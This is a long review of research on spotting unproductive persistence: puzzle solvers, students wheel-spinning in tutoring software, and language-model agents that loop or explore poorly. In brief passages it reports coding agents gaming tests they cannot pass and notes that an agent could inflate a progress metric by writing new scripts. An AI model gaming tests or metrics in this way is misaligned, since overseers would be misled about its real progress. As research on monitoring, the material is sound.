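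dots needed from the next line = dots left / lines left

At the start, this is 9/4, or 2.25. Suppose someone draws along the top of the square, down the right side, back along the bottom and up the left side:

| Line | Dots left before it | Dots needed | New dots crossed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Second | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Fourth | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The first three lines all make enough progress, so someone who looks only one line ahead has no reason to reconsider until the last line. Requiring each line to make enough progress is a heuristic like those planners use, and it misleads here because lines that make good progress inside the square lead to a dead end.

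Chronicle and colleagues found the same trap in a puzzle with six coins in two rows of three. The solver has to form a ring in three moves by sliding one coin at a time, and each coin has to end up touching exactly two others. At the start, four coins are in the right places for a ring. Some first moves raise this to five, but they all block a coin that the solver needs to move later. The correct first move leaves the number at four. Of the 7,426 possible three-move sequences, only two produce the ring. People's performance fitted the prediction that they would choose moves that seemed to bring them closer.

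When no move makes enough progress, people accept less progress and try moves that seem worse. In the nine-dot puzzle, they sometimes draw a line beyond the square. If that attempt crosses out more dots than earlier ones, they tend to use the line again. Otherwise, they usually go back to drawing inside the square. This is a little like Go-Explore's archive, because people keep a promising step before they know whether it leads to a solution.

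If failure to make progress prompts people to look for new ideas, as the theory holds, a puzzle that makes them fail sooner may be easier. Ormerod, MacGregor and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual recoding of new ideas during and after solution*, tested this with a version of the puzzle that allows only three lines. The first line can cross out three dots, as required, but the second also needs three and can reach only two if it stays inside the square, so the solver runs into trouble after one line instead of three. In an experiment with 136 adults, 24 of the 69 who started with the three-line version solved it, compared with 9 of the 67 who started with four lines.

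People who had first tried the three-line version also did better on the standard one, and 29 of 69 solved it. Trying the standard version first didn't help with the three-line version. Ormerod and colleagues think that people get new ideas by comparing their failed attempts. For example, two attempts might each cross out five dots with two lines but differ in the length of the lines and the angle between them. The solver can then vary length and angle deliberately. If this is right, failed attempts can be productive exploration even when none is close to the solution.

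The experiment is inconclusive. Participants saw the solution to the first puzzle before they tried the second, so some of the improvement may have come from the solution and not from their own failures. The researchers also mention that three lines may be easier because they make people think of three rows of dots, while four make people think of the sides of a square. In earlier experiments, telling people to draw outside the square didn't help much, although an older theory holds that people get stuck because they wrongly assume they have to stay inside it.

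In *Modelling insight*, Ormerod, Rusconi and colleagues turned the progress-monitoring theory into a computer program. Like people, the program rarely solves the standard puzzle. It also reproduces an odd result from earlier experiments, in which people given the first line did better if it stayed inside the square than if it went outside, even though a line going outside looks like a hint. According to the theory, solvers who start inside run out of good moves sooner and so start looking for alternatives sooner.

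An observer could set a similar requirement for an agent by dividing the work left by the budget left. If a coding agent has 12 failing tests to fix and 60 steps left, it has to fix one test every five steps on average. If it fell behind, it would have reason to look for another approach, and its next steps would show whether it was acting on that evidence. Keeping up would be much weaker evidence, since the first three lines in the nine-dot example meet the requirement and still lead to failure.

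### From puzzles to long projects

In these experiments, people spent between half a minute and 20 minutes on each problem, and the researchers knew that every problem had a solution. Someone working for weeks on an open research question doesn't know whether a solution exists, and an impasse may mean that there isn't one. The studies are also too short to show wheel-spinning, in which a student keeps practising without reaching mastery.

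Chronicle and colleagues say they have demonstrated their theory only on puzzles that require no special expertise. Solvers can easily count the remaining dots, and they know from the problem statement how many lines they have left. A programmer looking for the cause of a crash often has no comparable count, and may need expert knowledge to recognise which discoveries are progress. Schoenfeld's timelines are closer to this kind of work, but his example of expert behaviour, which he considers fairly typical, comes from a single mathematician.

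Recording what people think is difficult as well. Researchers often ask people to think aloud, but *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation* cites evidence that people stop talking just before an insight, and that talking makes them worse at solving problems, especially problems that require insight. People also report fewer impasses than their behaviour suggests. Silence could therefore mean that someone is stuck or that they are about to succeed. To avoid the risk of interrupting pupils' thoughts, Rott did not ask them to think aloud, but had them work in pairs so that their ordinary conversation would show what they were doing. This is less intrusive, but if a partner questions a pupil's idea, the pupil is no longer checking it alone.

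## Students who practise without learning

Schoenfeld's timelines each covered a single attempt at a problem, but tutoring software can follow students for a whole school year. It sets one problem after another on a skill, such as adding fractions, and logs every answer and hint request. Much of this software uses mastery learning, in which students practise a skill until they master it instead of doing a fixed number of problems. A student who can't master the skill may therefore get new problems indefinitely. In 2013, the education researchers Joseph Beck and Yue Gong named this wheel-spinning, after a car stuck in snow with its wheels turning.

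### Three right answers in a row

Software can't directly observe whether a student has understood something, so it needs a rule. A common one counts a skill as mastered once the student has solved three problems in a row at the first attempt. Beck and Gong classed a student as wheel-spinning on a skill after ten practice opportunities without mastery. Counting each student working on one skill as a case, Wan and Beck report in *Considering the influence of prerequisite performance on wheel spinning* that students were wheel-spinning in about 31% of cases in a program called the Cognitive Algebra Tutor and 38% in ASSISTments, a free online platform for school mathematics.

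The threshold of ten makes sense because most students who master a skill do so quickly. Rodrigo and Beck (2014), in *Understanding Wheel Spinning in the Context of Affective Factors*, studied 116 students in the Philippines who used a tutor on scatter plots for 80 minutes. When students mastered a skill, they did so within seven problems 90% of the time. Among students who tried at least three problems on a skill, 63.2% had mastered it by the 15th problem and 63.4% by the 20th. But few students attempted that many, so the rate may have stopped rising partly because most of those who hadn't mastered the skill had stopped practising.

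The rule can also be wrong about who has mastered a skill. Suppose students have an even chance of solving each problem and never improve. About 51% of them would still get three in a row right within ten problems, and so count as having mastered the skill. A student who reliably solves 80% of the problems would fail to get three in a row 4% of the time.

### A delayed test

Kai, Heffernan and colleagues (2018), in *Decision Tree Modeling of Wheel-Spinning and Productive Persistence in Skill Builders*, added a check on whether the learning lasted, using a year of ASSISTments data from 23,896 students. Some time after a student masters a set of problems on one skill, the platform can ask one more question about that skill. A student who got the earlier answers from a classmate, or by luck, is less likely to answer it correctly.

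Kai and colleagues called a student persistent after ten problems in a set. They counted the persistence as productive if the student answered three in a row correctly at the tenth problem or later and then passed the delayed test, and as wheel-spinning if the student failed the test or never got three in a row. This is close to the definition of productive exploration, because the label depends on what the student can do afterwards.

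Kai and colleagues applied both definitions to the same 75,481 cases. By their account, Beck and Gong's definition labels 46.9% of the cases as wheel-spinning and their own labels 9.1%. They argue that the older definition includes a great deal of productive persistence. But their counts show that slow learners explain only a small part of the gap:

| What happened | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
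| Mastered the skill before the tenth problem | about 37,400 | 49.5% |
| Quit before the tenth problem without mastery | about 29,100 | 38.6% |
| Reached ten problems, then mastered the skill and passed the delayed test | 2,093 | 2.8% |
| Reached ten problems, but never mastered the skill or failed the delayed test | 6,855 | 9.1% |

Only 11.9% of the students reached ten problems, so the 46.9% must also include at least 26,000 cases where a student quit earlier. A student who gives up after four problems may well be stuck, but hasn't persisted long enough to show it. Without the students who quit early, the older definition would label 11.9% of the cases as wheel-spinning, compared with 9.1% for the new one.

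The rate also depends on which cases are in the total. Kai and colleagues left out 211,612 cases in which a student had mastered the skill but had not taken the delayed test. Including them lowers the older definition's rate from 46.9% to 12.3%, although the definition labels about the same number of cases.

The delayed test still affects how slow students are judged. Of the 8,948 persistent cases, 2,093 (23%) were productive. A rule that ended practice after ten problems could have stopped these students just before they learned the skill. The true share may be higher, because slow students who mastered the skill but never took the test may have been excluded, while all those who persisted without mastering it were kept in the data. ASSISTments also makes students take a break after ten problems in a day, so some may have been counted as wheel-spinning only because they didn't come back.

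A one-question test is also noisy. Suppose 80% of the slow students who get three in a row have learned the skill. If those students answer the delayed question correctly 90% of the time and the others guess correctly 20% of the time, 24% of the group will fail, and a third of those who fail will have learned the skill.

### Predicting the result at the tenth problem

Kai and colleagues trained a detector on their labels for the persistent cases, using only each student's behaviour before the tenth problem. They started with 125 features, such as the number of wrong attempts, the number of hints and the time between problems. The final detector, a decision tree, used 15 of them.

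The AUC, or "area under the curve", measures the detector's accuracy. It is the chance that the detector gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen wheel-spinning student than to a randomly chosen productively persistent one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The detector's AUC was 0.684 when the training data could include the same students' work on other skills, and 0.636 when the detector was tested on students who weren't in the training data.

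No feature worked well alone. The best one, variation in the time between problems, had an AUC of about 0.55. A detector with three features reached 0.628, not far below the full detector.

The full tree picks out two patterns. In the first, a student used no hints on at least one problem, but on two or more of the last eight problems clicked through to the final hint, which gives the answer. Of these cases, 89% were labelled wheel-spinning. In the second, the student also used no hints on at least one problem, but rarely asked for the answer, and the time between problems varied little. This pattern is hardly informative, because 78% of these cases were labelled wheel-spinning, compared with 77% of all the persistent cases.

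Kai and colleagues report that the detector's precision stays above 75% even at 100% recall. Precision is the share of flagged students who really are wheel-spinning, and recall is the share of wheel-spinning students whom the detector flags. But because of the same base rate, flagging every persistent student would give 77% precision and 100% recall without any detector.

By the tenth problem, a student's behaviour provides a little evidence about whether more practice will help the student learn. That may be enough for a minor intervention, such as suggesting that the student ask a teacher for help. It is a weak basis for ending the practice, because the detector would often fail to distinguish slow learners from students who are stuck.

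### Two definitions of being stuck

*Early Detection of Wheel Spinning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) compares two definitions of wheel spinning on data from two sections of an algebra course and from a geometry tutor. One is Beck and Gong's. The other, predictive stability, uses a statistical model of what the student knows. At each step, the model predicts whether the student will get the next step right, first assuming the current answer is right and then assuming it is wrong.

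Suppose the forecasts are 42% and 41%. Another answer would give the software almost no new information, so it makes sense to stop. If the chance of a correct answer is then close to the highest value the model allows, the student counts as having mastered the skill. Otherwise, the student counts as wheel-spinning.

| Data | Wheel-spinning by Beck and Gong's rule | Wheel-spinning by predictive stability | Share of flagged cases that both flag |
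|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, first section | 6.6% | 24.2% | 22.2% |
| Algebra, second section | 0.56% | 2.17% | 14.1% |
| Geometry | 10.2% | 13.2% | 41.6% |

The last column counts every case that at least one definition flags. The two definitions mostly agree on students who do very well or very badly throughout, and disagree when the answers fluctuate. In one example, a student made a string of errors and then got three correct answers in a row before the tenth step. Beck and Gong's rule counted this as mastery, but predictive stability had already classed the student as wheel-spinning. In another, the three correct answers came after the tenth step. Beck and Gong's rule classed that student as wheel-spinning, but predictive stability did not. Neither definition includes a delayed test, so the comparison can't show which one was right about these students.

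### Why some detectors look much better

Zhang and colleagues also tested how early a detector could recognise wheel-spinning. Their most consistent model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. In the results they highlight, after four steps it had 77% precision and 64% recall under Beck and Gong's rule, and 91% and 81% under predictive stability. A detector that used only the share of correct answers so far did about as well under predictive stability, with 94% precision and 77% recall. But during the first three steps, almost all the models had precision and recall below 20% under Beck and Gong's rule.

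*Early Detection of Wheel-Spinning in Cognitive Tutors* presents a detector that also uses only the sequence of answers. In data from 123 geometry students, it found about 75% of the wheel-spinning cases, as Beck and Gong define them, by the fifth practice opportunity. Its overall accuracy was above 70%.

These results look much better than those of Kai and colleagues, but the task is easier. Zhang and colleagues' detectors had to tell wheel-spinning students from everyone who mastered the skill, including those who got their first three problems right. Kai and colleagues compared wheel-spinning students only with others who had also struggled for ten problems. Both of Zhang and colleagues' definitions are also calculated from the student's right and wrong answers, so a detector that counts correct answers already has part of the label. A delayed test provides evidence separate from those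 answers.

Another detector shows how hard the narrower comparison can be. Kai and colleagues explain that it had to pick out wheel-spinning students, as judged by humans, from a group who had all failed to master the skill. It flagged most of the group. The review *Ineffective Learning Behaviors and Their Psychological Mechanisms among Adolescents in Online Learning* reports a recall of 79% but a precision of only 25%.

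Someone overseeing a long run usually faces this harder comparison. A quick success needs no decision about whether to continue, so the detector mainly needs to do well on runs that are still going without success. Wang, Kai and Baker (2020), in *Early Detection of Wheel-Spinning in Assistments*, therefore treat students who don't persist as a third group, separate from both wheel-spinning and productive persistence.

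Owen, Roy and colleagues also started with slow learners in *Detecting Wheel-spinning and Productive Persistence in Educational Games*. They studied young children who used a mathematics game at school for 12 weeks, and focused on the half who passed the fewest final challenges relative to the number of activities they completed. Reviewers then looked at each child's whole record and judged that 79 children were persisting productively and 39 were wheel-spinning, with too little information to judge the other 14. So the reviewers, who had the benefit of hindsight, thought most of the slow children were making steady progress.

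Owen and colleagues then trained detectors to predict these final labels from the first four weeks of play. Adding the fifth or sixth week improved the predictions only slightly. This suggests waiting a little longer doesn't always make the decision much easier.

Students have to keep trying for a while either to succeed or to wheel-spin, so persistence alone is a poor predictor of which will happen. Palaoag, Rodrigo and colleagues (2016), in *Wheel-Spinning in a Game-Based Learning Environment for Physics*, found that persistence made both more likely.

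### Stuck students who game the tutor

Gaming the system means exploiting a tutor's features to move on without learning, for example by clicking through hints until one gives the answer. Rodrigo and Beck's results suggest that students may be stuck before they start doing this, so laziness may not be why they don't learn.

In their study, trained observers watched each student 24 times, for 20 seconds at a time, and noted the student's mood and behaviour. The analysis covered the 106 students who had solved at least 60 problems. After adjustment for what students knew beforehand, the share of skills on which a student was wheel-spinning had a correlation of 0.44 with gaming and 0.48 with confusion. The correlation with boredom was only 0.15, which could easily be due to chance. Rodrigo and Beck conclude that the problem for wheel-spinning students is mostly not knowing what to do, rather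 than not caring.

To look for causes, the researchers used a program that checks which correlations disappear when it adjusts for another variable. For example, confusion was correlated with wheel-spinning, but not after the program adjusted for how often a student was concentrating, so it drew no direct link between the two. It did draw arrows to gaming from both wheel-spinning and boredom.

This evidence is only suggestive, because the sample was small and an unmeasured cause could change the result. The observers' notes also weren't linked to the moments when students were wheel-spinning, so the data can't show whether gaming or wheel-spinning came first. A student who gamed for the first half of the session and then got stuck could have the same totals as one who got stuck and then started gaming. The method also doesn't allow for the possibility that each behaviour causes the other.

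Gaming could cause wheel-spinning because a student who takes the answer from a hint hasn't solved the problem at the first attempt, so the run of correct answers starts again from zero. This may have happened in a case Rodrigo and Beck mention, where about half of the students had an animated helper called Scooter that turned red and looked angry when they gamed. Some students enjoyed this and gamed on purpose. The correlation between gaming and wheel-spinning was 0.58 with Scooter and 0.30 without, but with only about 50 students in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

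Scooter also gave extra exercises on material that students had skipped by gaming, but students were wheel-spinning on an average of 37% of skills with or without Scooter. In contrast, *From disengagement to re-engagement* cites a randomised trial in ASSISTments in which having to wait for hints helped students prone to gaming, although it didn't fully remove their disadvantage. Being stuck may lead students to game the tutor, and gaming may then keep them stuck.

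More problems of the same kind are unlikely to help students who are stuck because they lack earlier knowledge. Wan and Beck looked at how well ASSISTments students had done on the prerequisites for a skill before starting it. Students with the weakest preparation were wheel-spinning 50% of the time, compared with 10% for those with the strongest. But adding this information to an existing detector raised its AUC only from 0.884 to 0.888, and performance on two randomly chosen skills helped about as much. Weak preparation may therefore partly reflect a student's general ability or motivation. Knowing about it is still useful to a teacher, who can go back to equivalent fractions with a student who is stuck on adding fractions.

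Gaming also makes a student's progress harder to measure. A student who keeps taking answers from hints may finish many problems, so an observer who counts finished problems will see steady progress. Counting only answers given without hints avoids this, but doesn't catch a student who copies from a classmate. A later question that the student has to answer alone can catch both hint-taking and copying. Coding agents sometimes game tests they can't pass, so the number of passing tests can mislead an observer in the same way.

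## Language-model agents that repeat themselves

A language-model agent usually leaves a more detailed log than a student does. It acts through tool calls, such as running a command or searching a document, and each call returns some text. If the agent repeats a call and gets the same text back, it has probably learned nothing from that step.

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, define a loop this way. If *a*ₜ is the call at step *t* and *o*ₜ is its result, then

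step *t* is a repeat if (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ) = (*a*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ) for some earlier step *i*

and a run loops if it contains at least one repeat. In one of their examples, an agent had to count groups of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it had not marked that server as visited. The second and third searches were repeats. The definition includes the result because repeating a call can be sensible, as when a coding agent edits a file and runs the same test again.

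OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, has a more lenient rule. According to Chen and colleagues, it treats an agent as stuck only after four consecutive steps with the same call and the same result. This gives the agent a few chances to recover, but it never detects an agent that alternates between two calls, which Chen and colleagues' rule detects as soon as the agent repeats the first call and gets the same result.

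### Do loops cause failure?

Chen and colleagues ran six models on CodeGym, which turns coding puzzles into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls.

| Model | Share of looping runs that failed | Share of other runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4% | 12.8% |
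| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% |
| Average | 59.5% | 33.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was four times as likely to fail in a run with a loop as in a run without one, but more than half of its looping runs succeeded. Stopping each of its runs at the first repeat would have ended more runs that went on to succeed than runs that went on to fail.

The table doesn't show that loops cause failure, because hard tasks tend to take longer and a longer run has more chances to contain a repeat. For Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the odds of failure were 1.62 times as high on tasks with a loop as on tasks without one. But they were 2.00 times as high on tasks where the agent repeated a call and got a different result, which isn't a loop. If wasted steps were the main cause of failure, we would expect loops to have the stronger association with it.

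A better test is to prevent the repeats and see whether the agent succeeds more often. Chen and colleagues tried a blocker that refuses to run a repeated call and returns the earlier result with a warning. They also tried ending the run, or reminding the model, whenever it seemed stuck. Their own method, DeLoop, pairs each looping call in the agent's past runs with the first later call that broke the loop, and trains the model to prefer the call that broke it. This doesn't require knowing which runs succeeded.

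| Change to Qwen3-8B | Runs that loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Block repeated calls | 5.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| End the run when stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
| Remind the model when stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| DeLoop training | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

The blocker prevented almost all the loops, but the model didn't solve more tasks. It still tried to repeat a call in 71% of tasks, about as often as before. Ending stuck runs saved 13% of the steps but lost about the same share of the successes, so steps per solved task stayed at about 60. For this model, looping seems to be more a symptom of being stuck than the cause.

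DeLoop helped larger models more. It cut Qwen3-32B's loop rate from 38.5% to 12.9% and raised its success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%. Qwen3-14B improved by a similar amount. A more capable model may make better use of the saved steps, so loops may cause some of its failures. But the training could also have improved the model's choices in other ways, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from removing loops.

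### Forgetting what it has tried

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so agents on long tasks often replace the older part of their log with a summary. This made Qwen3-8B loop much more often. It looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history, 57.3% when the software summarised anything beyond 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text), and 64.7% when the limit was 2,048 tokens.

To test whether forgetting caused the repetition, Chen and colleagues took 300 points from the middle of runs and asked the model for its next action. The model repeated its most recent call 3.3% of the time when the log still contained that call and its result, and 48.8% of the time when the researchers deleted them.

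But forgetting explains only some of the loops. The model still looped in 29.0% of runs when it could see everything it had done. Even with summaries, a quarter of all runs repeated a call that was still in the model's context word for word.

### Looping less by doing less

An agent can also avoid loops by giving up early. Chen and colleagues paused Qwen3-8B's runs just before a repeat and let different versions of the model choose the next action. The untrained model ended the run with an answer 3.6% of the time, and the trained one 24.0% of the time.

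This didn't necessarily make the trained model worse. On 164 of the 300 test tasks, it answered within four steps on average. It succeeded in 30.1% of its runs on these tasks, taking 2.7 steps on average, while the untrained model had the same success rate but took 13.0 steps. The extra ten steps were flailing, since they didn't raise the success rate. Most of them probably weren't loops, because only a quarter of the untrained model's steps across all tasks were exact repeats.

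Training with a higher learning rate did cause harm. The loop rate fell to 0.7%, but the model took only 1.6 steps per task and solved 19.3% of tasks. Ranking agents by loop rate alone would have placed this model above the version that solved 25.9%.

Chen and colleagues prove a simple limit. Suppose that, given what the agent can see, each action it takes after the first summary has at least a probability δ of being a repeat. If the agent makes at most ε repeats per task on average, then

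average number of actions after the first summary ≤ ε / δ

With δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the agent can take only half an action per task. To loop less and still complete its tasks, it has to get better at telling a repeat from a new action.

### Going in circles on a grid

Counting repeated calls doesn't show whether an agent had anything better to do. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an environment where the answer is known at every step. An agent moves around a grid and learns about a cell only by visiting it. Some cells contain tasks, and the agent can complete some tasks only after others. The tasks have names such as 9J7T, so the model can't infer their order from prior knowledge.

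A task is pending if the agent has found it and is now able to complete it. The useful destinations, or targets, are the pending tasks and the unvisited cells next to visited ones. If the final task is pending, it is the only target. Park and colleagues then check each move as follows:

1. If the agent enters an unvisited cell or completes a pending task, this is a progress event. The move is fine and all the counts below start again.
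2. Otherwise, if the move brings the agent no closer to any target, it is an error.
3. If the move brings the agent closer and there is only one target, it is fine.
4. If there are several targets, the move is an error if it raises the stale score.

The stale score covers the moves since the last progress event:

stale score = cycles + crossings beyond two + visits beyond two

The first term is the number of separate loops in the agent's path, which equals the number of different connections it has used, minus the number of different cells it has visited, plus one. The second term counts the agent's crossings of each connection between neighbouring cells after the first two, and adds up these counts. It leaves out the first two because an agent has to enter and leave a dead end to explore it. The third term counts visits to each cell in the same way.

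Suppose an agent keeps moving back and forth between two cells in the middle of a corridor that has an unvisited cell at each end. Every move brings it closer to one of the unvisited cells, so the distance check never finds an error.

| Move | Position | Crossings so far | Visits to A | Visits to B | Stale score | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
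| 2 | A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 3 | B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | B | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | Yes |

The third crossing is the first error, and each later one adds two points. The OpenHands rule would never flag this agent, because the agent never makes the same move twice in a row. Chen and colleagues' rule would also flag the third crossing, but it would wrongly flag an agent that walks down a familiar corridor a second time to complete a task that has just become possible. That walk shows the agent nothing new, but the agent has to make it to reach the task.

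Park and colleagues call a mistake an exploration error if the agent should have been looking for new cells, and an exploitation error if it should have been completing a task it already knew about. If either would have been reasonable, the mistake counts as both. Across 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate explained almost all of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.947), while the exploitation error rate explained almost none (R² = 0.006). An agent that doesn't explore never finds the tasks it needs, and it can have a low exploitation error rate because it knows of few tasks.

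This strong relationship comes from averages for 13 models, so it doesn't show how well errors early in one run predict that run's outcome. It also arises partly from the game's move limit, because each move an agent fails to spend exploring when it should leaves fewer for finding the tasks. Still, there is some evidence that exploring more helps. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63% to 80% when it was instructed to prioritise exploration, and fell to 50% when it was instructed to prioritise known tasks.

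### Without a map

An observer could build much of this map from the agent's own log, which lists every cell it visits. On a real task, it is harder to decide what counts as a cell. The grid has a limited number of unvisited cells, so entering one is real progress. But if every new script counted as a new cell, a coding agent could keep resetting its stale score to zero by writing more scripts, like the robot that kept finding new places outside the maze.

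Real tasks also have meaningful names, which change how much exploration is needed. Park and colleagues tested this with a pasta recipe, where a model can guess that it needs to find the tomato sauce. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%, and it made fewer exploration errors. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made more exploration errors but still succeeded in 25% of runs. These results are uncertain, with only 20 runs in each condition, but they suggest that the link between exploration errors and success may be weaker outside the abstract grid.

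*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) applies a similar idea to web agents by tracking the state of the pages they use. All six agents it tested explored less successfully as the researchers added distractors. The two strongest lost about 10% of their success at exploring, while the others lost between 26% and 49%. However, the researchers generated the distractors themselves, so they knew what the agents were supposed to find.

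*Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) gives a rule that doesn't need a map. The rule labels an action exploratory if it tests or rules out a plausible branch and updates what the agent knows. A first failed attempt can qualify if it is informative, but further attempts without meaningful changes on a branch the agent has already ruled out count as noise. This is close to the definition of productive exploration, but somebody has to judge which attempts belong to the same branch and which changes are meaningful. The label also applies only to actions outside the core successful path, which an observer may not know until the run is over.

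### A penalty for seeing the same thing twice

Training an agent only to succeed can make it explore less. *Look Before You Leap* measured exploration as the share of checkpoints an agent reached in three text environments. Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on task rewards reduced its average coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%.

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, therefore added a penalty during training. The agent keeps a list *s*ₜ of every observation it has received in the current run, and after each action it gets an extra reward:

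extra reward = −γ if the new observation is already in *s*ₜ, and 0 otherwise

Over a run with *D* duplicate observations, the penalty totals −γ*D*. The researchers set γ to a fortieth of the reward for success, so 20 duplicates subtract half that reward. Unlike a curiosity reward, this penalty doesn't reward novelty, so it wouldn't attract an agent to a television showing random pictures. It wouldn't drive the agent away either, since every picture is new.

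Dupty and colleagues tested the penalty in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as cleaning a knife and putting it on a table. They trained two copies of a small model with identical settings, except that one had no penalty, and compared them after 100 training steps:

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Observations that repeat an earlier one | 59.3% | 37.0% |
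| Searching actions that reveal something new | 43.5% | 67.4% |
| Runs in which the agent finds the target object | 76.6% | 87.5% |
| Tasks completed | 39.1% | 57.8% |

After 50 training steps, the model with the penalty was repeating fewer observations than the other model (51.5%, against 66.1%), but both had a training success rate of about 21%. After 100 steps, its success rate was 49.3%, against 41.9% for the other model. An observer could therefore have seen the fall in repetition before the improvement in success. The researchers trained each version only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

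After longer training, the agent completed 94.0% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 86.7% for GiGPO, a strong earlier method. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent completed 78.3% and GiGPO 65.0%. Dupty and colleagues also trained GiGPO themselves to compare the two agents' behaviour. In WebShop, its rate of repetitive steps was 43.3%, only slightly higher than their own agent's 40.8%, so less repetition doesn't seem to explain much of the improvement in WebShop.

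The penalty also changed how the agent fails. In failed ALFWorld runs, 72% of GiGPO's observations were duplicates, compared with 27% for the agent with the penalty, which usually kept exploring until it ran out of steps. DeLoop has a similar effect. Given Qwen3-8B's loop and success rates, at least 43% of its failing runs must have contained a loop before training, and at most 8% did afterward. Looking for repeats will therefore miss most of the failures of an agent that has learned not to repeat itself.

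Another weakness is that the penalty depends only on the observation, not on the action that produced it. In ALFWorld, every impossible action returns "Nothing happens", so the penalty usefully discourages all impossible actions after the first. But if the agent that tests ten modules for a bug got the same line, "no fault found", from each clean test, the penalty would apply to every clean test after the first, even though each one rules out another module. Chen and colleagues' rule avoids this mistake because it also compares the calls.

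Exact matching can also miss repetition. If a log includes the time of day, no two observations are identical. Dupty and colleagues suggest comparing meanings instead of exact text in such environments, but an observer would then have to decide how similar two observations must be to count as a repeat.

### Different questions about the same hill

An agent can also get stuck without repeating anything. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, tested language models on a hidden curve over the numbers from 0 to 10. A model could choose a number and learn the curve's height there, up to 48 times. Its score was the greatest height it found divided by the curve's maximum. The curve had seven hills, each at most a quarter as high as the maximum, and one tall, narrow peak.

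In a typical failure, Qwen2.5-7B explored with its first six queries and used the other 42 close to low hills it had already found. Every query could be a new number with a new result, so a loop detector would miss this failure. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.33 on average and GPT-5 scored 0.72. A program of a few lines scored 0.97 by spreading 80% of its queries across the whole range and using the rest near the best point.

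The program also clusters its queries, but only at the end. Whether clustering is a bad sign therefore depends on how much of the range the agent has covered and how much budget remains. An observer could easily measure both here. Coverage is much harder to measure on a coding task, where ten edits to one function may all be versions of the same idea.

More queries didn't help the models much, but splitting them did. When Qwen2.5-7B used its 48 queries in four independent runs of 12 and kept the best result, its score doubled to 0.66. GPT-5's score on a similar search through a tree rose from 0.63 to 0.94. A single long run could have asked the same questions, so the improvement shows that the models were using their long runs badly. If *q*(*x*) is the chance of success with *x* queries, splitting them into *p* runs helps when

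1 − (1 − *q*(*x*/*p*))ᵖ > *q*(*x*)

For example, if a 12-query run succeeds 10% of the time and a 48-query run succeeds 20% of the time, then at least one of four independent 12-query runs will succeed 34% of the time. This is the same logic as restarting a planner. The models in this study are at least a year old, and GPT-5 did very little reasoning before each query, so current models may explore better.

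### When a repeat is worth making

In the curve experiment, asking about the same number twice is always a waste because the answer never changes, but when measurements are noisy, repeating one can be the best choice. Karim and Keon gave each agent in their simulated laboratory 60 measurements to find a good candidate among 160,000. Each reading had a random error of about 7% of the true value.

Suppose two candidates have true values of 8.0 and 7.5. If the agent measures each once, the worse candidate looks better 27% of the time. Measuring each four times reduces this to 11%, but takes six more measurements, a tenth of the budget, which the agent could have used to try six new candidates.

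Karim and Keon compared the models with simple fixed strategies to judge how much re-testing was reasonable. On an artificial set of candidates, re-tests made up 24% and 38% of measurements for the two strategies without inside information.

| Agent | Share of measurements spent on re-tests | True value of final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.0% | 7.76 |
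| Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.1% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 7.69 |
| Simple strategy that re-tests less | 23.8% | 7.87 |
| Simple strategy that re-tests more | 37.6% | 7.93 |

Every model chose a worse candidate than both strategies did. The three models that re-tested most explored too little, so the best candidate they measured was relatively poor. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the first strategy, but often chose a candidate because of a single lucky reading.

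A loop detector would miss most of this re-testing. A noisy measurement gives a slightly different number each time, so by Chen and colleagues' definition an agent could measure one candidate 60 times without looping. Noise alone doesn't explain the heavy re-testing, though. When Karim and Keon removed the noise, the three heavy re-testers still used between half and nearly all of their measurements on re-tests, although a second reading could no longer give them new information.

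An observer can't set a fixed limit on re-tests either. On data from two real proteins, with the same noise, the best simple strategy used at most 1% of its measurements for re-tests. By that standard, even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used 11% and 15%, re-tested too much.

### Showing an agent what is left

Giving agents a record of their past actions did little to reduce repetition in two studies, though it should help if agents repeat themselves because they lose track of what they have done. When Chen and colleagues used summaries that listed every action the agent had taken, Qwen3-8B still looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs, about as often as with an ordinary summary. Karim and Keon gave the three heavy re-testers a table of all their readings, which changed the share of re-tests by at most five percentage points.

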